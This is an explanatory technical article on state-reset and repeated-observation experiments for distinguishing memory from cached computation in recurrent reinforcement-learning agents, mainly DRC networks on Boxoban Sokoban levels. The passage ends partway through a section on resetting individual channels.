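# State-reset and repeated-observation tests for telling memory from computation in recurrent agents

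## What a recurrent agent's hidden state can be used for

A recurrent agent is a program, usually trained by reinforcement learning (by reward for successful behaviour), whose neural network passes some of its own activations from one time step to the next. These activations are the agent's hidden state. The agent can use them to act on things it no longer observes, and to continue a calculation from earlier steps about things still in view. Both uses make the agent do better with its state than without it, so the improvement alone doesn't show how the agent is using the state. State-reset and repeated-observation tests are meant to distinguish the two uses. An experimenter erases the state, swaps it for the state of another episode, holds the observation fixed while the network keeps running, or changes how many times the network runs before each action.

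### Memory and computation in one update

Write $x_t$ for the observation at step $t$ and $s_t$ for the hidden state at the end of that step. A recurrent policy updates its state and then draws an action from it:

$$s_t = g(s_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t).$$

A memoryless policy chooses actions using only the current observation, $a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x_t)$, so it returns the same action probabilities whenever it receives the same observation. A recurrent policy may return different ones, because its previous hidden state $s_{t-1}$ may differ. An environment step is one cycle of observing, acting and receiving the next observation. Earlier steps can affect the present action only through the current observation and $s_{t-1}$, which makes $s_{t-1}$ a convenient place to intervene.

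Most writing on recurrent agents treats the hidden state as a memory. Observation memory is information in the state about past observations that the current observation does not contain. For example, suppose a coloured lamp at the entrance to a corridor tells the agent which way to turn at the far end. Red means left, green means right, and the lamp goes out after one step. The junction looks the same in both cases, so the agent can get the colour only from its state, however much computation it does on the current observation.

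On the standard reading, which *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) sets out, the hidden state is a filter. It compresses the observations and actions so far into a belief $b_t = p(w_t \mid x_{0:t}, a_{0:t-1})$, a probability distribution over the true situation $w_t$, which is all an agent needs from its history to act well. There is evidence that training produces something like this. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) tracked recurrent networks as they learned to estimate the value of actions. The hidden states became more correlated with the belief about the variables that mattered for control, while their information about irrelevant variables fell.

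The other use is to cache computation, which means storing intermediate or finished results, such as a plan, that the agent could work out again from the current observation if the network ran for long enough. In a maze seen from above, with every wall, the agent and the goal always in view, finding a route may take more passes through the network than the agent gets before it has to move. It might find part of the route during the first step and more during the second, then keep the finished route in its state while it walks. The word "caching" comes from *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019), which describes networks without recurrence as "incapable of caching implicit iterative planning steps over time steps".

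*HRM-Agent* (Dang and Rawlinson, 2025) trains a small recurrent network to reach a goal in mazes much like this one, fully visible and with doors that open and close at random. One variant started each environment step from the state it had reached at the end of the previous step, and the other started every step from a random vector. Dang and Rawlinson measured the distance between the network's state after its first pass within a step and its state after the last. This distance was smaller in the variant that carried its state over, and in that variant it was larger on steps where a door had changed. In the randomly generated mazes, the same variant also learned efficient routes to the goal sooner in four of five training runs. Dang and Rawlinson conclude that the agent reuses its earlier plan. They may well be right, but the distances don't establish this, because the maze looks nearly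 the same from one step to the next and a carried state that encoded only the walls would also change little within a step.

### Why a stored plan is hard to classify

A plan in the hidden state, such as the route through the maze, persists through time just as the remembered colour of the lamp does, and erasing the state removes both. If the experimenter then keeps the observation unchanged and lets the network run for as long as it needs, the network can work out the route again but cannot recover the lamp's colour.

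Even this criterion leaves some cases unclear. Suppose that two routes are equally short and that the agent settled on the left one while standing still. The maze determines what both routes are but not which one the agent picked, so the choice is strictly a fact about the past. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports a case like this, in which editing an agent's hidden state could lock it into one of two equally good plans. It still seems best to count such a plan as cached computation, because an agent that has to choose again loses little, and once it has taken a step to the left, the left route is shorter and the tie is gone.

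Trained networks also mix memory and computation in their hidden state. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) studied recurrent agents foraging in an open environment and found that a linear decoder could recover an agent's position up to 50–100 steps into the past or future from its current hidden state. The past positions look like memory and the future ones like a plan. But decoding shows only that the information is present, not that it affects the agent's actions, so the tests covered here change the state instead of only reading it.

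### What full observability does and does not imply

Separating memory from computation depends largely on the choice of task. A task is fully observed when $x_t$ contains everything about the present situation that affects the reward and what can happen next. Chess is almost fully observed, while a card game in which players discard face down is partly observed. A task has Markov dynamics when the next situation depends only on the present one and the action.

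With both conditions in place, an optimal policy needs no memory. *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (2020) states the result as a lemma: some policy $\pi^{opt}$ that depends on the current state alone satisfies

$$V(\pi^{opt}; s) = \sup_{\pi \in HR} V(\pi; s) \quad \text{for every state } s,$$

where $V$ is the expected discounted reward and $HR$ is the set of all policies that may use the whole history. The reason is simple enough. Two histories that end in the same situation leave the agent with the same options and the same consequences, so an action that is best after one of them is best after the other.

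Partial observation can make memory useful but doesn't guarantee it. The best memoryless policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best history-dependent policy, as *Future memories are not needed for large classes of POMDPs* (2022) notes. But on 60% of the problem instances in that paper, the best memoryless policy came within 20% of the best history-dependent one.

In a fully observed Markov task, an optimal agent doesn't need to remember the past. If an agent still performs better when it carries its hidden state from step to step, the state is probably saving it some computation, though the benefit alone doesn't prove this.

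The theorem is about optimal policies, and trained agents are not optimal. A fallible agent can benefit from a record of its own failures even when everything is in view. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*. An agent sees a picture of a garment and has to name it, with a penalty for each wrong answer, and the same picture stays up until the answer is right. The task is fully observed because the picture determines the label. Yet an agent trained in the standard way kept repeating the same wrong answer when it misread a new picture. A variant that went through the labels by elimination did better on new pictures, and elimination requires a memory of the answers already tried. Ghosh and colleagues argue that this is general, because limited training leaves an agent uncertain about situations it has not met, which makes a fully observed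 task implicitly partly observed. In a maze, a faint trace of having visited a place before could similarly help a mediocre agent out of a loop.

Computation also includes more than planning. A network might store an encoding of the walls in its state and use it at the next step. That encoding is a cached result, and losing it would hurt performance, but it is not a plan. Tasks that seem fully observed can also hide relevant information, usually a time limit. An agent with three steps left should sometimes act differently from one with a hundred, and the screen may not show how many steps remain.

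### Sokoban and the Boxoban levels

Most of the published experiments use Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box stands on a target. The player can push only one box at a time and can never pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and a single careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) describes the game as fully observable and deterministic. Sokoban is also computationally hard (PSPACE-complete). It therefore roughly fits the argument above, which calls for a game where the agent can see everything but has a lot to work out.

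In Guez and colleagues' version, the agent earns 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it puts on a target. It loses 1 for taking a box off a target and 0.01 for every step. An episode ends after 120 steps. Taufeeque and colleagues kept this limit but raised the step penalty to 0.1. Their agent observes a 10 × 10 pixel image with one pixel per square, which leaves no room for a clock, so the remaining time is, strictly speaking, hidden.

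The levels come from *boxoban levels* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2018), a public collection with three grades of difficulty. Each level is a 10 × 10 grid with four boxes and four targets. The solve rates below are the best that any of Guez and colleagues' agents achieved.

| Set | Levels | Origin | Best solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 900,000 training, 100,000 validation, 1,000 test | Straight from the level generator | 99% |
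| Medium | 450,000 training, 50,000 validation | New levels that a small agent, with its state reset at every step, failed in ten attempts | 95% |
| Hard | 3,332 | Medium levels that a larger agent, with its state intact, failed in ten attempts | 80% |

The 2019 paper calls the two validation sets "test" sets, which can confuse a comparison of results.

The medium set consists of levels that the filtering agent, in effect a memoryless policy, failed to solve. That agent solved about 95% of the easy levels, so most unfiltered levels need no carried state, as one would expect from the theorem. An advantage for carried state on the medium set is therefore partly a product of the selection, and its size there is weak evidence of its size on ordinary levels.

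### The DRC architecture

The agent in most of these studies is the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, which Guez and colleagues introduced. An LSTM is a recurrent unit that keeps a cell state $c$ and an output $h$, with learned gates that regulate how much old content stays, how much new content enters and how much goes out. A ConvLSTM lays $c$ and $h$ out as a grid and updates them with small filters that are the same at every square. In Sokoban each square of the board thus has its own stack of numbers in the hidden state, and a square's new content depends mainly on its immediate neighbours. (A pooled summary of the whole board also goes to every square, so that some information can travel faster.)

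A DRC($D$,$N$) has $D$ such layers. An encoder first turns the observation $x_t$ into a grid of features $i_t$. One application of the whole stack of layers is a tick, and at tick $n$ layer $d$ computes

$$c_d^n,\, h_d^n = \mathrm{ConvLSTM}_d\left(i_t,\; c_d^{n-1},\; h_d^{n-1},\; h_{d-1}^n\right),$$

that is, its new contents from the encoded observation, its own contents one tick ago and the output of the layer below. The bottom layer has nothing below it and takes the top layer's output from the previous tick instead. Put all the cell states and outputs together as $s = (c_1, \dots, c_D, h_1, \dots, h_D)$ and call one tick $f$. The network runs $N$ ticks per environment step:

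$$s_t = \underbrace{f(f(\dots f(s_{t-1}, i_t) \dots, i_t), i_t)}_{N \text{ times}}$$

After the last tick, the top layer's output goes to a small ordinary network that produces the action probabilities and an estimate of future reward.

Two features of this equation matter for the tests. First, the observation enters at every tick, so the network never has to store the board to keep working on it. Second, the state passes from the last tick of one environment step to the first tick of the next just as it does between ticks within a step, and only $i_t$ changes. If the observation stays the same, an additional step is equivalent to $N$ additional ticks.

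The usual choice is DRC(3,3), which applies nine layers in sequence before each action. Its state contains 19,200 numbers for a 10 × 10 board with 32 channels per layer. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of unfiltered test levels, against 96% for a feed-forward network with about 25 times as many parameters. It solved even more levels when given extra steps on the opening position before its first move. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) analysed a trained DRC(3,3) and found filters that extend a path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. A carried state might help because nine layers can extend a path only a short way, so a long path will often need several environment steps. An agent that lost its state after each step would have to keep starting over.

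### Where to look in the state

What to look for in an agent's hidden state depends on whether the state serves as a memory or holds cached computation. Someone interpreting the agent would search a memory for facts about earlier observations, such as the colour of a lamp, and cached computation for information about events that have not happened yet. Bush and colleagues looked for future events in a DRC(3,3). They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's activations, to predict for each square whether the agent would push a box off it later in the episode and in which direction. Probes on the cell state did far better than probes on the raw observation. One would expect this if the cell state holds computed results, because the board determines the puzzle but a linear classifier cannot extract the solution from it.

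Taufeeque and colleagues found that they hardly needed probes, because 59 of the 96 channels in their network's three layers directly represent future movements of the boxes or the agent. When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, one channel stores the second move until the first is over.

The distinction between memory and computation also matters when the interpreter wants to change what the agent does. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues edited their agent's state to force worse plans on it. In most cases, once they stopped editing, the agent formed a better plan and followed it. By contrast, a false memory of the lamp would have lasted to the end of the corridor, because nothing in view could correct it.

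## Preparing the test: task, controls and measures

Most of the preparation for these tests is building a task on which memory and cached computation would produce different results. The rest is making sure that the agent fails for the intended reason.

### Three versions of one task

The experimenter puts the lamp from the corridor into the maze seen from above and gives the maze two exits. The lamp's colour indicates which exit brings the reward, so the agent has to know the colour and work out a route. The experimenter builds three versions of this task and erases the agent's state partway through an episode.

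| Version | If the state served only as memory | If the state held only computation |
|---|---|---|
| One exit, no lamp, everything in view | No loss | The agent loses its route and has to find it again |
| Two exits, lamp goes out after the first step | The choice of exit falls to chance | The agent loses its route; its choice of exit was at chance all along |
| Two exits, lamp stays lit | No loss | The agent loses its route and has to find it again |

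The lit-lamp version is a useful control even though the plain maze is also fully observed. The plain maze lacks the second exit and the rule about colours, so it differs from the dark-lamp version in more than what the agent must remember. The lit and dark versions differ only in whether the colour stays in view. Let $L = J_{\text{intact}} - J_{\text{erased}}$ be the return an agent loses when the experimenter erases its state. Then $L_{\text{dark}} - L_{\text{lit}}$ estimates the return lost by forgetting the colour, because the other losses from erasure, such as losing the route, occur in both versions. This assumes the agent uses its state in much the same way in both, which is most plausible for a single agent trained on a mixture of the two.

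*Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) provides ready-made pairs of this kind. Each of its ten small video games has a fully observed and a partly observed version with the same underlying dynamics, image size and actions, so one network can play both and can switch between them mid-episode. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes three versions of the game Battleship. In the first, the agent sees only whether its last shot hit; in the second, it sees a grid of all its hits and misses; and in the third, it also sees the ships. Like the lit lamp, the grid keeps in view what the agent would otherwise have to remember.

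Before erasing anything, the experimenter should check that the intact agent does nearly as well with the dark lamp as with the lit one. Wang and colleagues call this difference the Observability Gap. If it is large, the agent never learned to remember the colour, so erasure has nothing to remove. Long delays make this failure more likely. *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents* (Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues, 2024) reports on an LSTM trained by imitation on a corridor with a cue at the entrance. The LSTM did well at lengths up to 150 and succeeded 87% of the time at 300, but its performance collapsed at 600.

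The delay should also be the same in every episode. Cherepanov and colleagues define a correlation horizon

$$\xi = t_r - t_e - \Delta t + 1,$$

where the event to remember starts at step $t_e$ and lasts $\Delta t$ further steps, and the agent needs it at step $t_r$. In a fully observed task every horizon is 1. They tested an agent that could see only its last 14 steps in corridors where $\xi$ varied between 7 and 22, and its success rate was high. With $\xi$ fixed at 22 it failed. The short corridors had hidden the limit.

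### Tasks that only look fully observed

A loss with the lamp lit is evidence of cached computation only if the observation contains everything that matters. Velocity is the standard example of missing information. One frame of a video game shows where the ball is but not where it is heading, so researchers usually give agents four consecutive Atari frames and treat the stack as a full observation. CartPole, a simulated pole balanced on a moving cart, becomes partly observed when the experimenter removes the velocities from the agent's inputs.

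Other omissions from the observation are easier to miss. Pleines, Pallasch and colleagues (2022) built a game called Mortar Mayhem for *Generalization, Mayhems and Limits in Recurrent Proximal Policy Optimization*. In one of its tasks, the agent sees a list of ten movement commands at every step and has to carry them out in order, with five steps for each. Only recurrent agents learned the task. Agents without recurrence averaged no more than 0.1 out of a possible 1.0 on new levels, because they could not keep track of their place in the list, which the observation does not mark. Sokoban's hidden time limit is a milder omission of the same kind, and an experimenter can reduce its influence by testing early steps.

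Information can also go missing inside the agent. In Sokoban, Guez and colleagues compared the DRC with an ordinary LSTM that has no spatial layout. Their encoder produces 3,200 numbers for each board, and the DRC receives all of them, but the LSTM receives a version compressed to 200. Two boards that differ by one wall might look nearly the same after this compression. As the agent moves and the image changes, different details may get through, and a recurrent network could collect them in its state. It would then be using memory of past observations even though the whole board is in view. To check whether information is being lost, the experimenter can train a separate network to reconstruct the board from what the recurrent layers receive.

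A more general check follows from the definition of a Markov task. If the observation is complete, then

$$P(x_{t+1}, r_t \mid x_t, a_t) = P(x_{t+1}, r_t \mid x_{0:t}, a_{0:t}),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward. The experimenter trains one network to predict the next observation and reward from the present observation and action, and another to predict them from the whole history. If the history helps, something is probably hidden. In Sokoban this is a fair test because predicting a single move takes almost no computation, so a predictor with the history gains little from having had longer to work on the board.

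### How the past reaches the agent without the hidden state

The opposite mistake is to overlook a second way for information about the past to reach the agent. Erasing the state then reduces performance only a little, even when the task needs memory.

Frame stacking is the most obvious way an agent can use earlier observations without remembering them. If the agent receives the last four frames, the last frame with the lamp lit is still in its input three steps later. Cherepanov and colleagues warn that Atari games with frame stacking may give unrepresentative results in tests of memory. To avoid this problem, the experimenter can either supply one frame at a time, with velocities added as numbers where the task needs them, or make the delay much longer than the stack.

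Many agents also receive their last action and last reward as inputs. The last action can reveal part of a plan, because an agent that has just turned left towards an exit can carry on in that direction. Pleines and colleagues trained agents with and without these inputs on the list-of-commands task. For agents without recurrence, the last action helped slightly, but the last reward did not. Training an agent without these inputs is better than blanking them during the test, because blanked inputs would be unfamiliar to the network and could themselves make it fail.

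A step counter fixes the problem of the hidden time limit, but in Mortar Mayhem the agent could also use it to work out which command was current, because each command takes five steps. A counter is safe only where the agent can't use elapsed time to infer what the test hides.

Finally, the environment can hold a record. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) argues that reaching a goal takes a certain amount of memory capacity, and that objects in the agent's surroundings must supply whatever the agent lacks. The paper relates this to stigmergy, the coordination of behaviour through such objects. In a wide corridor, an agent could walk along the left wall after a red lamp and the right wall after a green one, so its position would still indicate the colour after the experimenter erased its state. A corridor one square wide prevents this. Alternatively, the experimenter can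 measure how much the environment reveals by training a classifier to guess the colour from the observation at the junction alone. Accuracy above chance means that the observation still carries information about the colour.

An experimenter cannot close this route in Sokoban, because the positions of the boxes and the agent are the puzzle. Once the agent has pushed a box halfway to a target, the board shows part of the plan, so an agent that loses its state has less left to work out. A reset should therefore harm performance less as the level nears completion, for reasons unrelated to how much the state contains. A test can allow for this by recording how many pushes remain at each reset and comparing resets at similar stages.

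### Controls

The first control is the intact agent, run on the same levels under the same conditions. Some levels are hard for any agent, so using the same levels makes the comparison more precise. For example, if the intact agent alone solves 45 of 1,000 levels, the altered agent alone solves 5, both solve 905 and neither solves the rest, the solve rates are 95% and 91%. The standard error of the difference is about 0.7 percentage points, compared with about 1.1 if each agent had been tested on a separate sample of levels. The test also needs more than one network, because different training runs produce different networks. When Guez and colleagues gave their agents extra steps before the first move, they tested five networks on the same 5,000 levels.

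The conditions under which scores are measured matter as much as the scores themselves. Lafuente-Mercado, Rus and Rusch (2025), in *Quantifying Memory Use in Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Range*, rebuilt an agent's state at every step from a limited number of recent observations. In a task that required repeating the observation from ten steps earlier, the agent scored 0.98 with this truncated history and 0.56 with its state intact. An agent may well do better when its state can't drift over a long episode. But the 0.56 was measured at the end of training and the 0.98 in separate evaluation trials, so the different conditions may account for some of the gap.

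A network without recurrence shows how well an agent can do from the current observation alone. In Sokoban, Guez and colleagues trained a plain convolutional network with about as many parameters as the DRC(3,3), roughly two million, and it solved 92% of unfiltered levels against the DRC's 99%. The carried state cannot be credited with all seven points, because the networks also differ in design. An LSTM with compressed input, which is recurrent and has a similar number of parameters, solved only 74%.

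Wang and colleagues measured this confound on the fully observed games by subtracting a memoryless agent's score from the score of an agent with memory. They call the difference Memory Bias, and on average it was negative for all seven memory designs they tried. Tao and colleagues found the opposite in simulated robots, where recurrent agents missing some of the measurements often beat memoryless agents that had all of them. The non-recurrent network is therefore a reference for how hard the task is, and the effect of the state has to be measured by comparing an agent with an altered version of itself.

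The last control is a sham intervention. The experimenter runs the whole procedure, pausing the network, copying out its state and writing it back, but changes nothing. With the same random seed, the agent should then take exactly the same actions as the untouched one. If it doesn't, the procedure itself is changing the agent's behaviour, for example by restoring the cell state without the output or writing at the wrong tick. Pleines and colleagues describe a bug that a sham run would catch. If a programmer mistakenly passes an empty value as the hidden state, PyTorch silently substitutes zeros. In a reset experiment, this could turn every condition into a reset.

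### What to measure

Solve rate, or return, measures what the agent achieves, but it is coarse. An agent can lose its plan, find another and finish the level anyway. To see the immediate effect of an altered state, the experimenter compares the action probabilities at one step, $\pi$ with the intact state and $\tilde\pi$ with the altered one. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

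$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tilde\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\tilde\pi(a)},$$

which is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose that the intact agent turns left at the junction with probability 0.98 and that without its state it turns left or right with equal probability. The divergence is then about 0.60 (using natural logarithms). In the other direction, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde\pi \,\|\, \pi)$ is about 1.27, so a study should state which of the two it reports. The divergence also takes no account of consequences. If two routes are equally short, switching from one to the other can produce a large divergence and cost the agent nothing.

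Probes, like those that Bush and colleagues trained on a DRC, measure what information the state contains without changing the network. A linear probe for a fact $y$, such as the colour of the lamp, computes

$$\hat p(y \mid s) = \mathrm{softmax}(W s + b),$$

where the experimenter fits $W$ and $b$ on states from some levels and tests them on others. A second probe on the raw observation shows how much of the fact was readable without the state. In these tests, probes are most useful after the alteration, when they can track whether the colour or the route comes back. They can also misread an altered state because they have met only ordinary ones, so a probe's failure right after a reset doesn't prove that the information has gone.

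Some recent measures leave the state alone and estimate how strongly past observations influence the present output. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues call theirs Temporal Range. Let $y_s$ be the network's action output at step $s$, in a sequence of $T$ steps. Then

$$w_t = \frac{1}{T-t} \sum_{s=t+1}^{T} \left\| \frac{\partial y_s}{\partial x_t} \right\|, \qquad \hat\rho_T = \frac{\sum_t w_t\,(T-t)}{\sum_t w_t}.$$

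The weight $w_t$ is the average sensitivity of later outputs to the observation at step $t$, and $\hat\rho_T$ is meant to give the average number of steps that the agent looks back. The absolute values of $\hat\rho_T$ are hard to interpret. A policy that perfectly repeats the previous observation looks back one step, but it scores about 7.7 on a 32-step sequence. This is because the formula averages each $w_t$ over all later steps but always measures the lag to the end of the sequence. Trained networks scored between 8 and 12 on that task. Comparisons between tasks are more informative. All four kinds of network scored higher in CartPole without positions than with them, though one did so only marginally.

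In any case, this kind of sensitivity can't distinguish memory from computation. If an agent works out a route from the first observation and then follows it, its later actions depend on that observation even though the same maze is still in view. Wang and colleagues found that the first two-thirds of an episode considerably influenced agents' value estimates in their fully observed games. They interpret this as a learning fault they call value smearing. Carried-over computation would have the same effect, but their interpretation is more likely because memory lowered the agents' scores in those games.

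### Acting freely or following a recording

If the experimenter lets the agent act on its own choices after altering its state, one wrong move leads to a situation that the intact agent would rarely have reached, where the network has had less training and may make further mistakes. In Sokoban, a single mistake can also make the level unsolvable. If the alteration adds a 1% chance of such a mistake at each step, an agent that would have solved every level in 60 steps now solves only $0.99^{60}$, or about 55%, of them. The same change in a maze without traps might add only a few steps. A drop in solve rate therefore depends on how easily the agent can recover from mistakes in that task, as well as on how much it needed its state.

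A recorded trajectory lets the experimenter give the intact and altered networks the same observations, so any difference between them comes from the state. The experimenter first runs the untouched agent and saves every observation and state. At a chosen step, they replace the state, compute the action probabilities and continue feeding in the recorded observations, whatever the altered network would have done. If the divergence between the two networks' action probabilities shrinks over the following steps, the altered network is returning to the behaviour of the intact one.

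Wang and colleagues used recordings to alter the state indirectly. They added noise to one past frame, or shuffled the first few observations, and measured how the estimated values of the actions changed later. Even a single noisy frame could change these values long afterwards. Shuffling had a similar effect, although each shuffled frame was one the agent might ordinarily see. One of the games was Minesweeper, and if they used its fully observed version, the agent no longer needed anything from the original past frames. A lasting divergence on a recording may therefore mean only that the network works poorly from an unusual state, and the choice of replacement state has to take this into account.

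A recording also shows only whether the state affects the agent's choices in situations that the intact agent reaches. It can't show whether an agent without its state would find another way to solve the level or recover from its own mistakes. In Sokoban, a recording gives the altered agent an advantage, because the intact agent has pushed the boxes to where they stand at each recorded step. The altered agent therefore sees a board that already reflects parts of a plan it might never have formed.

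## Resetting the hidden state at every step

The most direct way to test whether an agent needs its hidden state is to reset the state, replacing all or part of it with a fixed value such as zero. The agent must then act on the current observation and whatever its network can compute from that observation before the next move. A careless reset can remove too much or too little.

### Where the reset goes

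The reset belongs between environment steps, after the agent has acted and before the first tick on the new observation. A DRC($D$,$N$) treated this way computes

$$\tilde s_t = \underbrace{f(f(\dots f(s^0, i_t) \dots, i_t), i_t)}_{N \text{ times}}$$

where $s^0$ is the fixed replacement. The agent loses whatever it noted or worked out on earlier steps but keeps all $N$ ticks for the present one.

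Resetting between ticks as well would reduce this to $f(s^0, i_t)$, the result of the last tick alone. A DRC(3,3) would then choose its action after three layers of computation instead of nine. It would probably play worse even if it had never carried anything useful from one step to the next.

A full reset also has to block every path from the old state to the new one. In the DRC, these paths include the top layer's feedback to the bottom layer and the pooled summary of the board. The network computes both from $h$, so zeroing $h$ removes them too, unless the program stores them as separate variables. An easy way to check for leaks is to show the network the same board after two different histories, with the reset applied each time. The action probabilities should be identical to the last digit.

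Resetting only the cell state is a worse mistake. Within one layer, the update has the form

$$c^n = \phi^n \odot c^{n-1} + u^n \odot j^n, \qquad h^n = o^n \odot \tanh(c^n),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, $u$ is the new content, and $\phi$, $j$ and $o$ are the gates for old content, new content and output. The network computes all four from the encoded observation, the output of the layer below and the layer's own previous output $h^{n-1}$. The old state therefore has two ways in, through $c$ and through $h$.

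Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting learned search*, a version of their paper on path channels, compared resetting the cell state $c$ with resetting $h$ in a trained DRC(3,3). At the first tick of every step, they replaced one or the other in all three layers with its average over episodes. Replacing $c$ lowered the solve rate on medium levels by about 21%, while replacing $h$ left the agent unable to solve any. Someone who reset only $c$ would have badly underestimated how much this agent depends on earlier steps.

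The total failure without $h$ is hard to interpret, though, because an average of many states may be unlike any state that occurred in training. Some of the damage may come from this mismatch rather than from the lost information.

### One reset or many

If the experimenter erases the state once, just before step $t$, and then leaves the network alone, the network can start to rebuild what it lost. On recorded trajectories, the recovery curve shows how far it gets:

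$$\Delta_k = \mathbb{E}\left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_{t+k}) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde s_{t+k})\big) \right], \qquad k = 0, 1, 2, \dots$$

This is the divergence between the intact and altered agents' action probabilities $k$ steps after the first affected action, averaged over many recordings and choices of $t$.

Resetting the hidden state at every step of a recording gives only the first point of this curve. Each reset erases the effects of the one before, so the network's output at any step is the same as if the only reset had come just before that step. The later points, which show whether the agent recovers its plan, require single resets. Constant resets do provide more information when the agent acts freely, because its mistakes then change the boards it faces.

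If an agent needs three steps to work out its route through a maze, a single reset makes it hesitate for about three steps before it walks on as before, so its return hardly falls. With a reset at every step, it keeps repeating the first third of the search and may never find the way. In the corridor task, a single reset after the lamp has gone out reduces the choice of exit to chance, and further resets can't make that choice any worse. Comparing the loss after one reset with the loss under constant resets therefore tells us more than either does alone. If one reset reduces return only a little and constant resets reduce it a lot, the agent is probably losing something that it can rebuild, given more than one step.

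The recovery curve can mislead when the agent has lost a memory it needs only later. In the corridor, the agent has to go forward whatever colour the lamp was, so the intact and altered networks agree, $\Delta_k$ is close to zero, and the agent seems to have recovered. The networks diverge only at the junction, perhaps fifty steps later. A recording that ends before the junction will miss the loss, and probing for the colour helps guard against this.

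Constant resets can also make an agent fail by trapping it in a loop. An agent with no carried state that always takes its most probable action will do the same thing whenever it sees the same board. In Sokoban nothing moves unless the agent moves it, so an agent that returns to an earlier board will repeat the same loop until the time limit. Intact agents can wait without getting stuck. Taufeeque and colleagues found in earlier work that the DRC often waits a few steps before acting, and that its plan changes faster while it waits. Under constant resets, an agent that waits may keep waiting until the time limit, and its failure is then weak evidence about how much of the plan one step of computation could have recovered. Sampling actions from the policy's probabilities lets the agent escape some loops, and the number of unsolved levels that ended in a loop is worth reporting.

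There is also a middle course, which is to rebuild the state at every step from the last $w$ observations:

$$\tilde s_t^{(w)} = g(\dots g(g(s^0, x_{t-w+1}), x_{t-w+2}) \dots, x_t).$$

With $w = 1$, this is a reset at every step. Raising $w$ until the agent performs normally again gives a rough measure of how many steps it needs to carry its hidden state. In a fully observed puzzle, each extra observation mostly gives the network more time to compute on a board that has barely changed. With the lamp, performance stays low until the window reaches back to the step when the lamp was lit, and then jumps.

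### Training an agent under resets

So far the agent has had its state throughout training and loses it only during the test. Resetting such an agent shows what it relies on, which may be more than the task requires. For example, the agent might store the targets' positions in its state on the first step and read them from there afterwards, even though the targets never leave the board. A reset would then badly hurt its performance, although the task doesn't require storing the positions.

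To find out whether the task requires a carried state, the experimenter trains a new agent with resets from the start, so that it can learn to do without one. In the usual distributed set-up, many copies of the agent gather experience while a central program computes the updates. The copies and the central program must both apply the reset, or the updates will be computed for a different policy from the one that gathered the experience.

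Guez and colleagues selected the medium Boxoban levels using a small agent, a DRC(1,1) trained with its state reset at every step. If the state is reset to zero, every term that involves a previous state drops out of the update, leaving an ordinary feed-forward network. This network has two convolutional layers that encode the image, a single gated layer, and a small network that chooses the action. The agent solved 95% of unfiltered levels, compared with 99% for the DRC(3,3).

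The carried state may not explain the difference of four percentage points, because the DRC(3,3) also has three layers instead of one and runs three ticks instead of one. It therefore does nine layers of computation before each move, while the reset agent does one. Guez and colleagues also mention the 95% only in passing, in their account of how they made the levels, and don't say how long they trained the agent or whether it had met the levels before. Results from other networks show that the comparison is weak evidence.

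| Network | Carries its state? | Unfiltered levels | Medium levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(1,1) trained under resets (Guez and colleagues) | No | about 95% | selected because it failed them |
| ResNet (Guez and colleagues) | No | 96% | – |
| DRC(3,3) (Guez and colleagues) | Yes | 99% | – |
| DRC(1,1) (Taufeeque and colleagues) | Yes | 89.4% | 28.1% |
| ResNet (Taufeeque and colleagues) | No | 97.9% | 59.4% |
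| DRC(3,3) (Taufeeque and colleagues) | Yes | 99.3% | 76.6% |

Taufeeque and colleagues' DRC(1,1), which kept its state between steps, scored four points lower on unfiltered levels than Guez and colleagues' DRC(1,1), whose state was reset at every step. This doesn't show that carrying state does harm, because the two groups used different images and step penalties, and their networks differ in size. Guez and colleagues' network has 1.75 million parameters, while Taufeeque and colleagues' has 0.99 million according to *Trained learned planners*, the public repository that holds it. These differences may well affect the score by more than four points.

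A clean comparison would require training a DRC(1,1) and a DRC(3,3) in the same set-up, each with and without resets. The effect of carrying the state would then be the difference between two agents with the same layers and ticks. The public repository has only the two agents without resets, so the two with resets would still need to be trained.

The 95% still shows that at most about one in twenty unfiltered levels can require a carried state. Even those levels don't show a need for memory, because some memoryless policy is optimal in a task like this. If an agent trained under resets falls short, the likely reason is that it can't compute enough in one step (or that training failed to find the right policy). A deeper network should then do better without memory. The medium levels support this, since Taufeeque and colleagues' ResNet, which has no state, solves 59.4% of them. Depth would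 not help if the agent had to remember a lamp that has since gone out. Training increasingly deep agents under resets can therefore separate a lack of computation from a lack of information, although it takes a lot of compute.

### Resetting some channels and not others

Unlike a full reset, a partial reset can show which part of the state the agent depends on, if the experimenter has some idea of what the parts are. In a DRC, the natural parts are the channels, each holding one number for every square of the board.

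Taufeeque and colleagues labelled the channels by hand. They watched each one while the agent played, guessed its purpose and tested the guess. They found 20 channels that become active at a square when the agent will later push a box from there in a particular direction. Another 10 do the same for the agent's own moves, and 29 combine several directions. These 59 are the path channels. Of the other 37, eight represent the next action, eight mark where the targets, boxes or agent are, and 21 have no clear meaning.

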